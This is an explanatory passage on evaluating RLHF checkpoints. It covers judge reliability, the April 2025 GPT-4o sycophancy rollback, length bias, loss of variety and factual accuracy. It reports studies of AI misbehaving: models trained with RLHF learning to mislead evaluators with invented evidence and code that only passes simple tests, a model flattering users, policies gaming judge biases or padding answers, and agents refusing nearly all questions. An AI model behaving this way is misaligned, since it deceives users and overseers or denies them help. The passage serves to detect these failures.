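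GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators on 58.6 percent of helpfulness comparisons, while Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed on 63.2 percent. GPT-4 was still useful as a check because Meta had not optimized Llama 2-Chat for GPT-4's judgments.

Candidates on a shortlist tend to be close, and in close comparisons the reward model agreed less with annotators and human raters agreed less with each other. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7 percent of the time when they called one response significantly better, but only 54.7 percent when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Agreement between human raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest for models with similar win rates.

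Reading the outputs also showed that the third version wrote worse rhyming poems than earlier ones, even though the models were improving overall. The scores had not revealed this decline. The team fixed it by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. Poems are a small share of most prompt sets, so a checkpoint can lose the ability to rhyme and still have the best average score.

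### What a second judge adds

A second judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a reward model picks the worse of two checkpoints 20 percent of the time, and so does a second judge. If their mistakes are independent, they are right 94 percent of the time when they agree. If the second judge is wrong in 60 percent of the cases where the first is wrong, their accuracy when they agree falls to 86 percent, only a little better than the 80 percent from one judge.

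To test the use of a second reward model, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher score, a sign of overoptimization. A second reward model can therefore expose errors even when the same pool of crowdworkers supplied its data, but not errors that both models learned from those workers, and the team warn that their test is inconclusive for this reason. Crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, for instance, and a reward model trained on either half would probably learn to score such responses highly.

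A judge from another company is only partly independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models in general. A more accurate judge may therefore share more errors with other accurate models.

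When one model graded the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it would have gotten wrong. Such a judge could miss gains late in a training run, once the policy becomes more accurate than the judge. The models were graded on exam questions, though, and models' judgments of tone or usefulness may be less correlated.

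Adding judges doesn't remove an error they all share, as with Coste's five reward models. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when judges supply the reward and all doubt a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse such questions even when it could answer them correctly. If the same judges then chose the checkpoint, they would probably favor one that refuses them.

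Individual judges also have biases. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists preferences for longer responses, certain writing styles and systems that resemble the judge, as well as sensitivity to the order of the answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases and warns that policies may learn to exploit them when judges supply the reward. Fine-tuning a judge on human ratings doesn't solve this, because the judge inherits the raters' biases, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

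A judge's bias matters for choosing a checkpoint only if it affects the candidates unequally. Randomizing the order of answers largely cancels a preference for the first one. A judge that favors its own model family will favor every checkpoint of a run from that family, so this bias mostly cancels when the checkpoints are compared with each other, although it distorts their win rates against an outside model. A preference for long answers doesn't cancel if later checkpoints write longer answers.

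Even a judge that never changes can make different mistakes about different versions of a model. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, and derived this formula:

judged difference = J × true difference + D

J is the share of the old version's successes that the judge accepts, minus the share of its failures that the judge accepts. D is the effect on the reported change in success rate if those shares differ for the new version. Suppose J is 0.6 and the new version succeeds on 50 percent of tasks, down from 53 percent. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge reports a fall of 1.8 points, which is smaller than the true fall of 3 points but in the right direction. If the new version's failures look more convincing and the judge accepts 5 percentage points more of them, D is 2.5 points, and the judge reports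 an improvement of 0.7 points.

Li had three judges compare 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software problems, and used software tests to determine the true results. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors detectably favored one version. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated an upgrade that the tests couldn't confirm. The judges also accepted more failed solutions from more capable agents. Correcting a judge with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

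The tests are imperfect, and passing a test is different from pleasing a user, but better models may well write more convincing bad answers in conversation too. A team that wants to check its judge should therefore collect human labels on the checkpoints it is comparing, because labels from an earlier checkpoint may not show how the judge errs on a later one. The judge may also save few labels. With 80 labeled tasks, adding its verdicts narrowed Li's uncertainty about the difference between versions by only 5 percent. Most evaluation pipelines nevertheless treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

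### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to replace the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT with a new one. This release decision followed the same logic as choosing a checkpoint, since the company compared candidates on several measures and kept one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the choice went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them). Users' clicks sometimes favor agreeable responses, which probably strengthened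 the effect.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the candidate. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the candidate while OpenAI tracked their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

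Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, as they do before each launch. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good evaluation and A/B test results and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to launch the new version.

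The A/B test was a weak check because it partly repeated the training signal. A model that learns to earn thumbs-up clicks through flattery will tend to earn them in an A/B test too. Adding millions of users would have made the click measurements more precise, but it would not have shown whether the flattery was good for users.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that AI researchers are used to trusting what they can measure, and that a long list of good scores makes it easy to dismiss an unmeasured problem. He adds that the update may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. An overall win rate could easily hide such a failure. If those uses made up 5 percent of conversations, and a new version won only 10 percent of comparisons there but 55 percent elsewhere, it would still win about 53 percent overall.

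OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would give testers' impressions more weight. It also promised to broaden its offline evaluations, improve its A/B tests and, in some cases, let volunteers try models early. It said it would test more closely whether models follow its Model Spec, a public description of intended behavior that already discouraged sycophancy, and would announce even subtle updates.

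One failure doesn't show that testers' impressions are generally reliable. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers disliked a version that turned out to be fine, and a rule that let any vague doubt block a launch might block many good versions. A vague doubt is still a good reason to run a specific test. In this case, the team could have written prompts in which users describe a bad plan or a mistaken belief, then compared how often the old and new versions agreed with the users.

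### Three kinds of preference

"Human preference" can mean a rater's quick choice, a user's satisfaction or an expert's considered judgment, and these can favor different checkpoints.

Quick choices are cheap enough to collect by the thousand, so they are the most practical way to detect small differences between checkpoints. They are less useful when quality takes effort to check. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to reward honest responses but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The team's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons, which may reflect different standards as well as noise. Training can also make the problem worse. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that RLHF can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers.

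Users know what they needed and may find out whether the answer helped, but flattery is more likely to work on them because the responses discuss their own views and plans. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. Bai's crowdworkers did both. A team worried about sycophancy could have other people judge the same responses and see whether the ranking of checkpoints changes.

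Experts can check facts, apply a written standard and notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Their judgments may also produce steadier rankings. Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench were harder to overturn than those from Chatbot Arena, although MT-bench has fewer comparisons. They thought the likely reason was its expert annotators and carefully written prompts. But expert time is scarce, and by the formula above, 50 comparisons are enough to detect a difference reliably only if one checkpoint wins about 70 percent of them. A few experts are therefore better at finding serious faults than at ranking similar checkpoints.

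A sensible approach is to have raters narrow the field and experts examine the few checkpoints that remain. The experts' findings should stay separate from the raters' votes. If a team pooled 50 expert judgments with 5,000 quick choices by raters, a unanimous rejection by the experts would lower a checkpoint's win rate by less than one percentage point.

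## Repetition, length and loss of variety

Raters and experts read one or two responses at a time, so they can miss faults that appear only across hundreds of responses. Software can count some of these faults on every checkpoint with little computation. A response may repeat itself, at worst looping over one sentence until it reaches the length limit. A policy may also give nearly the same answer every time it sees a prompt, or use the same phrases whatever the prompt. Responses may grow longer without becoming more useful. These faults can occur separately. For example, a policy that gives everyone the same short, well-written poem has lost variety, but its responses are neither repetitive nor too long.

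### How training produces these faults

Repetition makes further repetition more likely. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes a test in which a language model was given a passage that repeated the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." With each repetition, the model assigned a higher probability to the next word of the sentence, and it soon became almost certain to continue the loop. *DharmaOCR* (2026) attributes such loops to several causes, including repetition in the training data and decoding (the procedure for picking each next word) that favors likely words.

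A model may therefore already produce loops before reinforcement learning begins. If the reward model gives loops lower scores, training should make them rarer. If it doesn't, the reward provides no incentive to remove them, and if it also favors long responses, looping becomes an easy way to earn reward. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping declined as models grew and instruction data improved, but became severe again with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. That working includes backtracking and reconsidering, which can easily turn into a loop.

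Sameness can arise even when the reward model is right. The policy that maximizes the full reward, including the KL penalty, is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". Take two responses that the SFT model is equally likely to write, and let one score 0.2 higher than the other. A gap of 0.2 means that about 55 percent of labelers prefer the higher-scoring response. With β at 0.05, the value that Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues used in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), the ratio between the two becomes exp(4), or about 55 to 1. A slight majority preference has almost eliminated the other response. Real runs usually stop short of this optimum, but they move toward it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also blames the goal of maximizing expected reward, which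 would explain why sameness persists even in carefully tuned runs.

Needless length usually comes from a reward model that overrates long responses.

### What to count

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a bigram is a pair. The share of repeated n-grams in a response is

repeated share = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

"The cat sat the cat sat the cat" has seven bigrams, of which three are distinct ("the cat", "cat sat" and "sat the"), so its repeated share is 1 − 3/7, or about 57 percent.

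| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Distinct n-grams as a share of all n-grams, usually across a set of responses |
| Self-BLEU | How much of each response's wording also appears in the other responses; higher means more alike |
| Embedding diversity | 1 minus the average similarity between responses, after software has turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning |
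| Mean length | Average number of words or tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) |
| Cut-off share | Share of responses that reach the length limit before they finish |

Kirk's team applied diversity measures in two ways. For per-input diversity, they drew 16 responses to the same prompt, measured how much those responses differed, and averaged the result over 500 prompts. This can reveal a policy that always gives the same answer to a question. For across-input diversity, they took one response to each of the 500 prompts and compared those, which can reveal a policy that writes in the same way about everything.

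### Where the counts mislead

A useful checklist can look almost as repetitive as a loop. Ten lines of the form "Check the fuel valve", each naming a different valve, contain 39 bigrams, of which 22 are distinct, so the repeated share is 44 percent. Longer n-grams separate the two cases better. The checklist contains no repeated four-word sequence, while the sentence about the cat still has a repeated share of 40 percent. However, even long n-grams can repeat for good reason in code, in songs with a chorus and in poems with a refrain.

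Distinct-n has a different problem, which is that it falls as responses get longer. If someone drew words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a text of 100 words would contain about 95 distinct words, and a text of 1,000 words about 632. Distinct-1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.63 even though the words were chosen the same way. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for this by dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws of the same length.

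N-gram measures of variety can also rise while variety of meaning falls, so tracking them alone can be misleading. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured 13 released checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3. On a story-writing task, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning model, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The team attributes this to the trained model using varied wording to say much the same thing. EAD also counts repetition within each story, so part of the rise may come from the trained model repeating itself less.

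Decoding settings change all these measures. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased diversity for every training method they tested, but reduced conciseness by up to 9.8 percentage points. Low temperatures encourage loops, and a decoding rule that forbids repeated phrases can hide a model's tendency to loop. Evaluators should therefore test checkpoints at the settings that users will get.

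### Fewer factual errors, more repetition

An overall preference doesn't record which faults a response has. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested whether that matters. Their models answered questions in a short paragraph, using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked the exact places where an answer went wrong, using three categories:

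- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, judged on parts of sentences
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, judged on sentences
- missing information, judged on the whole answer

The team trained a separate reward model for each of the three categories and combined the models in "fine-grained" RLHF. For comparison, the same annotators said which of two answers they preferred overall, and the team used those preferences to run ordinary RLHF.

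In a human evaluation of 200 test questions, ordinary RLHF greatly reduced factual errors compared with the supervised model, but its answers contained more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The team's automatic scores agree:

| Model | Parts of sentences free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence | Sentences free of factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.3% | 74.9% |
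| Ordinary RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% |
| Fine-grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% |

These scores come from the reward models used in fine-grained training, so they may overstate that method's performance. This source of bias doesn't apply to the supervised model's advantage over ordinary RLHF, which the human annotators also found. The result is less clear for repetition, because the first category combines it with two other faults. The team examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them concerned whether background information was relevant.

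Annotators preferred the fine-grained RLHF answer overall in 61 of the 200 comparisons and the ordinary RLHF answer in 49, with 90 ties. A difference that small could easily be chance, so a win rate would hardly have distinguished the two methods.

Wu's team also removed one reward model at a time. Without the relevance model, answers became 76 percent longer, and the share of sentence parts free of the three faults that model detects fell from 52 to 25 percent. The language model was copying large amounts of text from the passages. This version also had by far the highest completeness score, so anyone choosing by completeness alone would have picked it. Within a single run using all three reward models, the relevance score rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell at first and later rose, so the best checkpoint depended on which fault mattered more.

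### How much of the reward is length

If a reward model favors length, part of a checkpoint's higher reward may come from length alone. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much by sorting responses from before and after PPO into 20-token length ranges and measuring how far the reward rose within each range. Any remaining gain came from a shift toward longer responses.

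| Training data | Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from length. Few responses from after training could be matched with responses of similar length from before it, so the team repeated the analysis with a heavier KL penalty, which kept responses shorter. Even then, only 15.1 percent of the gain was not due to length. On Stack, responses were already close to the length limit before training, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

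The last two columns give win rates against the supervised model, with language models as judges. For the length-only reward, the team discarded the reward model and rewarded responses for approaching a target length L:

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

Training the policy on length did about as well as using a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. A preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain this. When the team drew eight responses from the supervised WebGPT model and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons. The policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. The team suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and loops, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with real description. A better win rate after PPO may therefore reflect a real improvement, but it's weak evidence that the reward model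 learned much beyond length.

The bias toward length was much stronger in the reward models than in their training data. In the WebGPT comparisons, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7 percent of the time, yet the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. Balancing the data by length sometimes helped. On Stack, it produced a policy that averaged 148 tokens and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57 percent of comparisons, but on WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance.

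Length control applies the same idea to win rates. One method compares only responses of similar length. Another adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = σ( θ_i − θ_j + γ(L_i − L_j) )

Here L is a response's length and γ is the advantage per extra token. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. If a later checkpoint's responses are 100 tokens longer and win 60 percent of comparisons, and γ is 0.003, its length-controlled win rate is about 53 percent. This correction can unfairly penalize a checkpoint whose extra tokens are useful, so the raw win rate is still worth reporting.

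More recent work suggests that length growth depends on the method and the data. Janiak and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety examples. DPO often made responses less concise than the supervised model's. So did KTO, a related method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. PPO tended to make responses more concise. But conciseness is hard to judge. The team's language-model judge agreed with human annotators on 63.2 percent of decisions about conciseness, compared with 77.6 percent for factuality. Counting tokens is more reliable but doesn't show which tokens were unnecessary.

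### When variety shrinks

Kirk and colleagues compared supervised and RLHF models that summarized Reddit posts. RLHF greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, in both wording and meaning, and slightly reduced the variety among summaries of different posts. Choosing the best of 16 supervised responses with the same reward model didn't cause this second loss, so the reward model alone can't explain it. In instruction following, they found no meaningful difference, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

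A heavier KL penalty lowered both performance and per-input diversity, although the formula for π* predicts that diversity should rise. A small KL distance therefore doesn't prove that a checkpoint has kept its variety.

Most of the loss of variety can occur before reinforcement learning begins. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the base model's embedding diversity and DPO another 4 percent, while reinforcement learning restored 4 percent. They think the large early loss came from training on the output of just two teacher models. In the version that answers directly, the three stages removed 38, 23 and 5 percent. Olmo's reinforcement learning relied mainly on automatically checkable answers, so training with a reward model based on human preferences may have a different effect. Still, a team should compare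 each checkpoint with the supervised model its run started from, because every checkpoint may look equally bad compared with the base model.

Some loss of variety is welcome because it comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers. To separate this from the rest of the loss, Karouzos's team measured diversity again among correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained, but on one set of programming problems less than 10 percent did.

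The losses that remain can matter a lot when users need more than one response. On those programming problems, the reasoning version solved 87.7 percent on the first try and the direct version solved 81.2 percent. With 16 tries each, the direct version solved 98.2 percent and the reasoning version 95.7 percent. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised success on one try but reduced it over many.

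Ordinary quality scores can't detect this loss because each response may be good on its own, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out. On the story-writing task, a judge preferred the final Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, even though the variety in a set of 16 stories had fallen from the equivalent of about 7 different stories to fewer than 3.

A model can also become repetitive through a single verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors highly while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. No failing evaluation or odd training metric revealed the habit, and a single mention in an answer was harmless. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that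 the personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. Measuring embedding diversity would probably miss a habit like this, but a list of the words whose frequency has risen most since the starting checkpoint might catch it.

### When to exclude a checkpoint

Responses that loop until they reach the length limit are useless for almost any purpose and easy to recognize, which justifies a threshold rule. A checkpoint that loops clearly more often than its starting point should be excluded, whatever its win rate. Software can flag responses that reach the limit while repeating the same long n-gram, and someone can quickly confirm that these aren't refrains or code. The test needs many responses, since finding no loops in 500 shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.6 percent. If many responses reach the limit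 without looping, the limit may be too low, and the team should raise it and test again before excluding any checkpoint.

A high repeated share or a rise in mean length is only a reason to read the responses more closely. The most informative responses to read are those with the highest repeated share and those that grew most between an earlier and a later checkpoint on the same prompt. A longer response is not a fault if the added text answers the question better. A fixed length limit makes sense only when the product has one, as with summaries that must fit on a phone screen.

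The right rule for variety depends on how people will use the model. A tool that gives one answer to each factual question loses little if all 16 samples agree, provided they are correct. For fiction, brainstorming or questions on which people reasonably disagree, it makes sense to require a minimum level of diversity, measured only among acceptable responses. Even then, someone should read several answers to the same contested question side by side, because an embedding score can't show which points of view have disappeared.

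## Factual accuracy

A response can be false even if it is varied, well written and free of repetition. Raters often miss factual errors because checking a claim takes much longer than reading it, and because precise dates and figures make a response look well researched even when the model invented them.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that the less accurate of two models can still win most preference comparisons. They used software to check the claims in long answers from two reasoning models and two ordinary models. The software confirmed 38.3 percent of the claims by the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 51.4 percent of those by Qwen-2.5-32B, yet GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68 percent of the time. QwQ did make more true claims per answer. DeepSeek-R1 made fewer true claims than DeepSeek-V3 and was less accurate, but still won 55 percent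 of comparisons.

### How RLHF misled human evaluators

Those comparisons used a model as the judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead tested people on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

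The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For reading, they tried one reward model based on judgments of similar arguments and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, to imitate the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
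|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. The last column compares outputs only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

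The trained reading models were better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. One of its programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests and fully convinced the evaluator, but passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests.

When the team rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Choosing between the policies by approval would therefore probably have favored one that had become more persuasive over one that had become more accurate. A human preference test can't replace a test of factual accuracy, even with capable and motivated evaluators.

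The time limits matter, though, because the correct answers in the reading task came from people who read without a limit. Human judgment can therefore establish the truth if people have enough time. The models were also small by current standards. The team compared only the start and end of training, so the experiment doesn't show when the harm began.

### Truth, faithfulness and calibration

"Accuracy" covers more than one property. A statement is true if it matches the world, and faithful if it matches a given source. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but false, and silently correcting the mistake would make it unfaithful. Wen's reading task tested faithfulness to a passage, as did most of the factual-error scores in the Fine-Grained RLHF experiments.

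A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. A calibrated model may still often be wrong, since one that is always 50 percent confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated.

### Checking a response claim by claim

A long response usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole response loses information. FActScore, from 2023, and its successors SAFE and VeriScore check each statement separately:

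1. A language model splits the response into small claims.
2. A search retrieves documents relevant to each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the documents support the claim.
4. The number of supported claims, divided by the number of all claims, gives the response's precision.

The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four claims, about her birthplace, birth year, the number of prizes and their field. Only the last is false (one prize was in chemistry), so precision is 75 percent.

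FActScore searches Wikipedia. VeriScore searches the web and extracts only claims that someone could verify, so it works on a wider range of topics.

Precision alone doesn't show how much a response tells the reader. A response with 9 true claims out of 10 has 90 percent precision, and one with 24 out of 30 has 80 percent. The longer response gives the reader 15 more true claims but also 5 more false ones. If each false claim cancels out the value of c true ones, the longer response is better when

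24 − 6c > 9 − c, so c < 3

For travel ideas, c may well be below 3. For drug doses it is surely far above.

VeriScore also estimates recall, meaning how much of the relevant information a response includes. It divides the number of supported claims by the median number of claims in responses to that set of questions. If the median is 20, a response with 9 supported claims has a recall of 0.45, and one with 24 has a recall of 1.2. Because a recall above 1 makes little sense, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report the number of supported claims instead. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist, written before training starts, of the facts a good answer should contain. A checklist can reveal omissions, though someone has to decide what belongs on it.

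### Gaining precision by saying less, or by changing the subject

The quickest way to raise precision is to leave out anything doubtful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways, and their results show why precision needs companion measures:

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
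| Supervised fine-tuning on its most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Same, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Same, then reinforcement learning for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Same, for precision and number of true claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Same, for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised precision by 11 points but reduced the number of true claims by a quarter. The win rate hardly changed, so this loss is visible only in the claim count.

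The model with the highest precision also made the most true claims in the table, but it had the lowest win rate because it had learned to add correct but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The response identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that the model had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A preference judgment is useful here because a non-expert can tell when an answer is off topic.

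A stricter reward gives credit only to responses with no detected errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) and reduced the share of false claims in long answers by 39.3 percent, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4 percent, compared with 22.8 percent when the reward was based on the share of correct claims.

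The team stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10 percent on any benchmark of general usefulness. This rule is sensible, but it may partly explain why the reported losses were small.

The share of error-free responses would be a poor selection metric on its own, because it favors short responses. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, a response with 10 claims is free of errors about 60 percent of the time, and one with 30 claims only about 21 percent.

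### Short answers and abstention

Short factual questions are much easier to grade. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, has 4,326 questions with a single correct answer each, and graders mark responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last category matters because answering "I don't know" does less harm than giving a confident made-up answer.

With N_c correct, N_w wrong and N_r refused answers, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, define

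accuracy = N_c / (N_c + N_w + N_r)

precision = N_c / (N_c + N_w)

RA-F1 = 2 · precision · accuracy / (precision + accuracy)

A checkpoint that answers one question in a thousand and gets it right has 100 percent precision, so precision means little without the refusal rate. Zhang's team trained 7-billion-parameter search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for a refusal. An agent whose chance of being right is p then earns more by answering only if p is greater than r. With r at 0, refusing never pays. Their results, converted to counts per 1,000 questions, were:

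| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 552 | 12 | 436 | 55.9% | 0.556 |
| 0.6 | 438 | 421 | 141 | 75.0% | 0.550 |
| Adjusted to each question's difficulty | 529 | 192 | 279 | 66.2% | 0.585 |

The first two agents have almost the same RA-F1 score, although the more cautious one gives 295 fewer wrong answers and 114 fewer correct ones. A better approach is to decide how much to deduct for each wrong answer. The agent with the adjusted reward is best if each wrong answer cancels half a correct one, and the agent that refused 421 questions is best if each cancels a whole one.

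Even a small reward for refusing can lead an agent to refuse almost every question, because refusing is much easier to learn than searching. In one experiment that skipped the initial supervised training, a reward of 0.05 produced an agent that refused 99.9 percent of questions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a reward of 0.1, which makes guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent.

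Training can also reduce appropriate refusals. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that four models became much less likely to refuse unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning. A selection set should therefore include some unanswerable questions.

Evaluators can tell whether a checkpoint has become cautious or lost knowledge by asking the same questions again and requiring a best guess. Chen, Asai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B. Training cut the model's share of wrong short answers from 60.6 to 27.6 percent when it could abstain, but hardly changed its accuracy when it had to guess. Training had left its knowledge about the same and made it withhold doubtful answers.

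The questions can be faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the original set to 1,000 questions. The largest cut removed 1,231 questions so that no two relied on the same source document, and later steps dealt with near-duplicates and conflicting sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed, from 55.1 to 55.6 percent, so the faults had little effect on that model's average. They matter more for close comparisons between checkpoints, because near-duplicates make the set look larger than it is. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, had annotators record up to four sources for each answer so that others could check it.

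### Answers supported by quotations

Another approach makes claims easier for people to check. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that answers questions and quotes a web page as evidence. Raters judged whether each answer was "plausible" (a reasonable and relevant reply) and whether it was "supported" (the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true).

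GopherCite's answers met both standards for 80 percent of a set of factual questions and 67 percent of a set that asked for explanations. When it declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward model scores, the figures rose to 90 and 80 percent. Out of 100 factual questions, that means about 60 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 good and 20 bad.

The software forced every quotation to match its source word for word, which rules out invented quotations like those that misled Wen's readers. But a real quotation can still mislead if the model takes it out of context or the source is wrong. For example, an advertisement may support a false claim about its product. The team found such failures on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The share of supported answers is therefore a good way to compare checkpoints on faithfulness to sources,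 but only an indirect way to compare them on truth.

### Confidence after each stage of training

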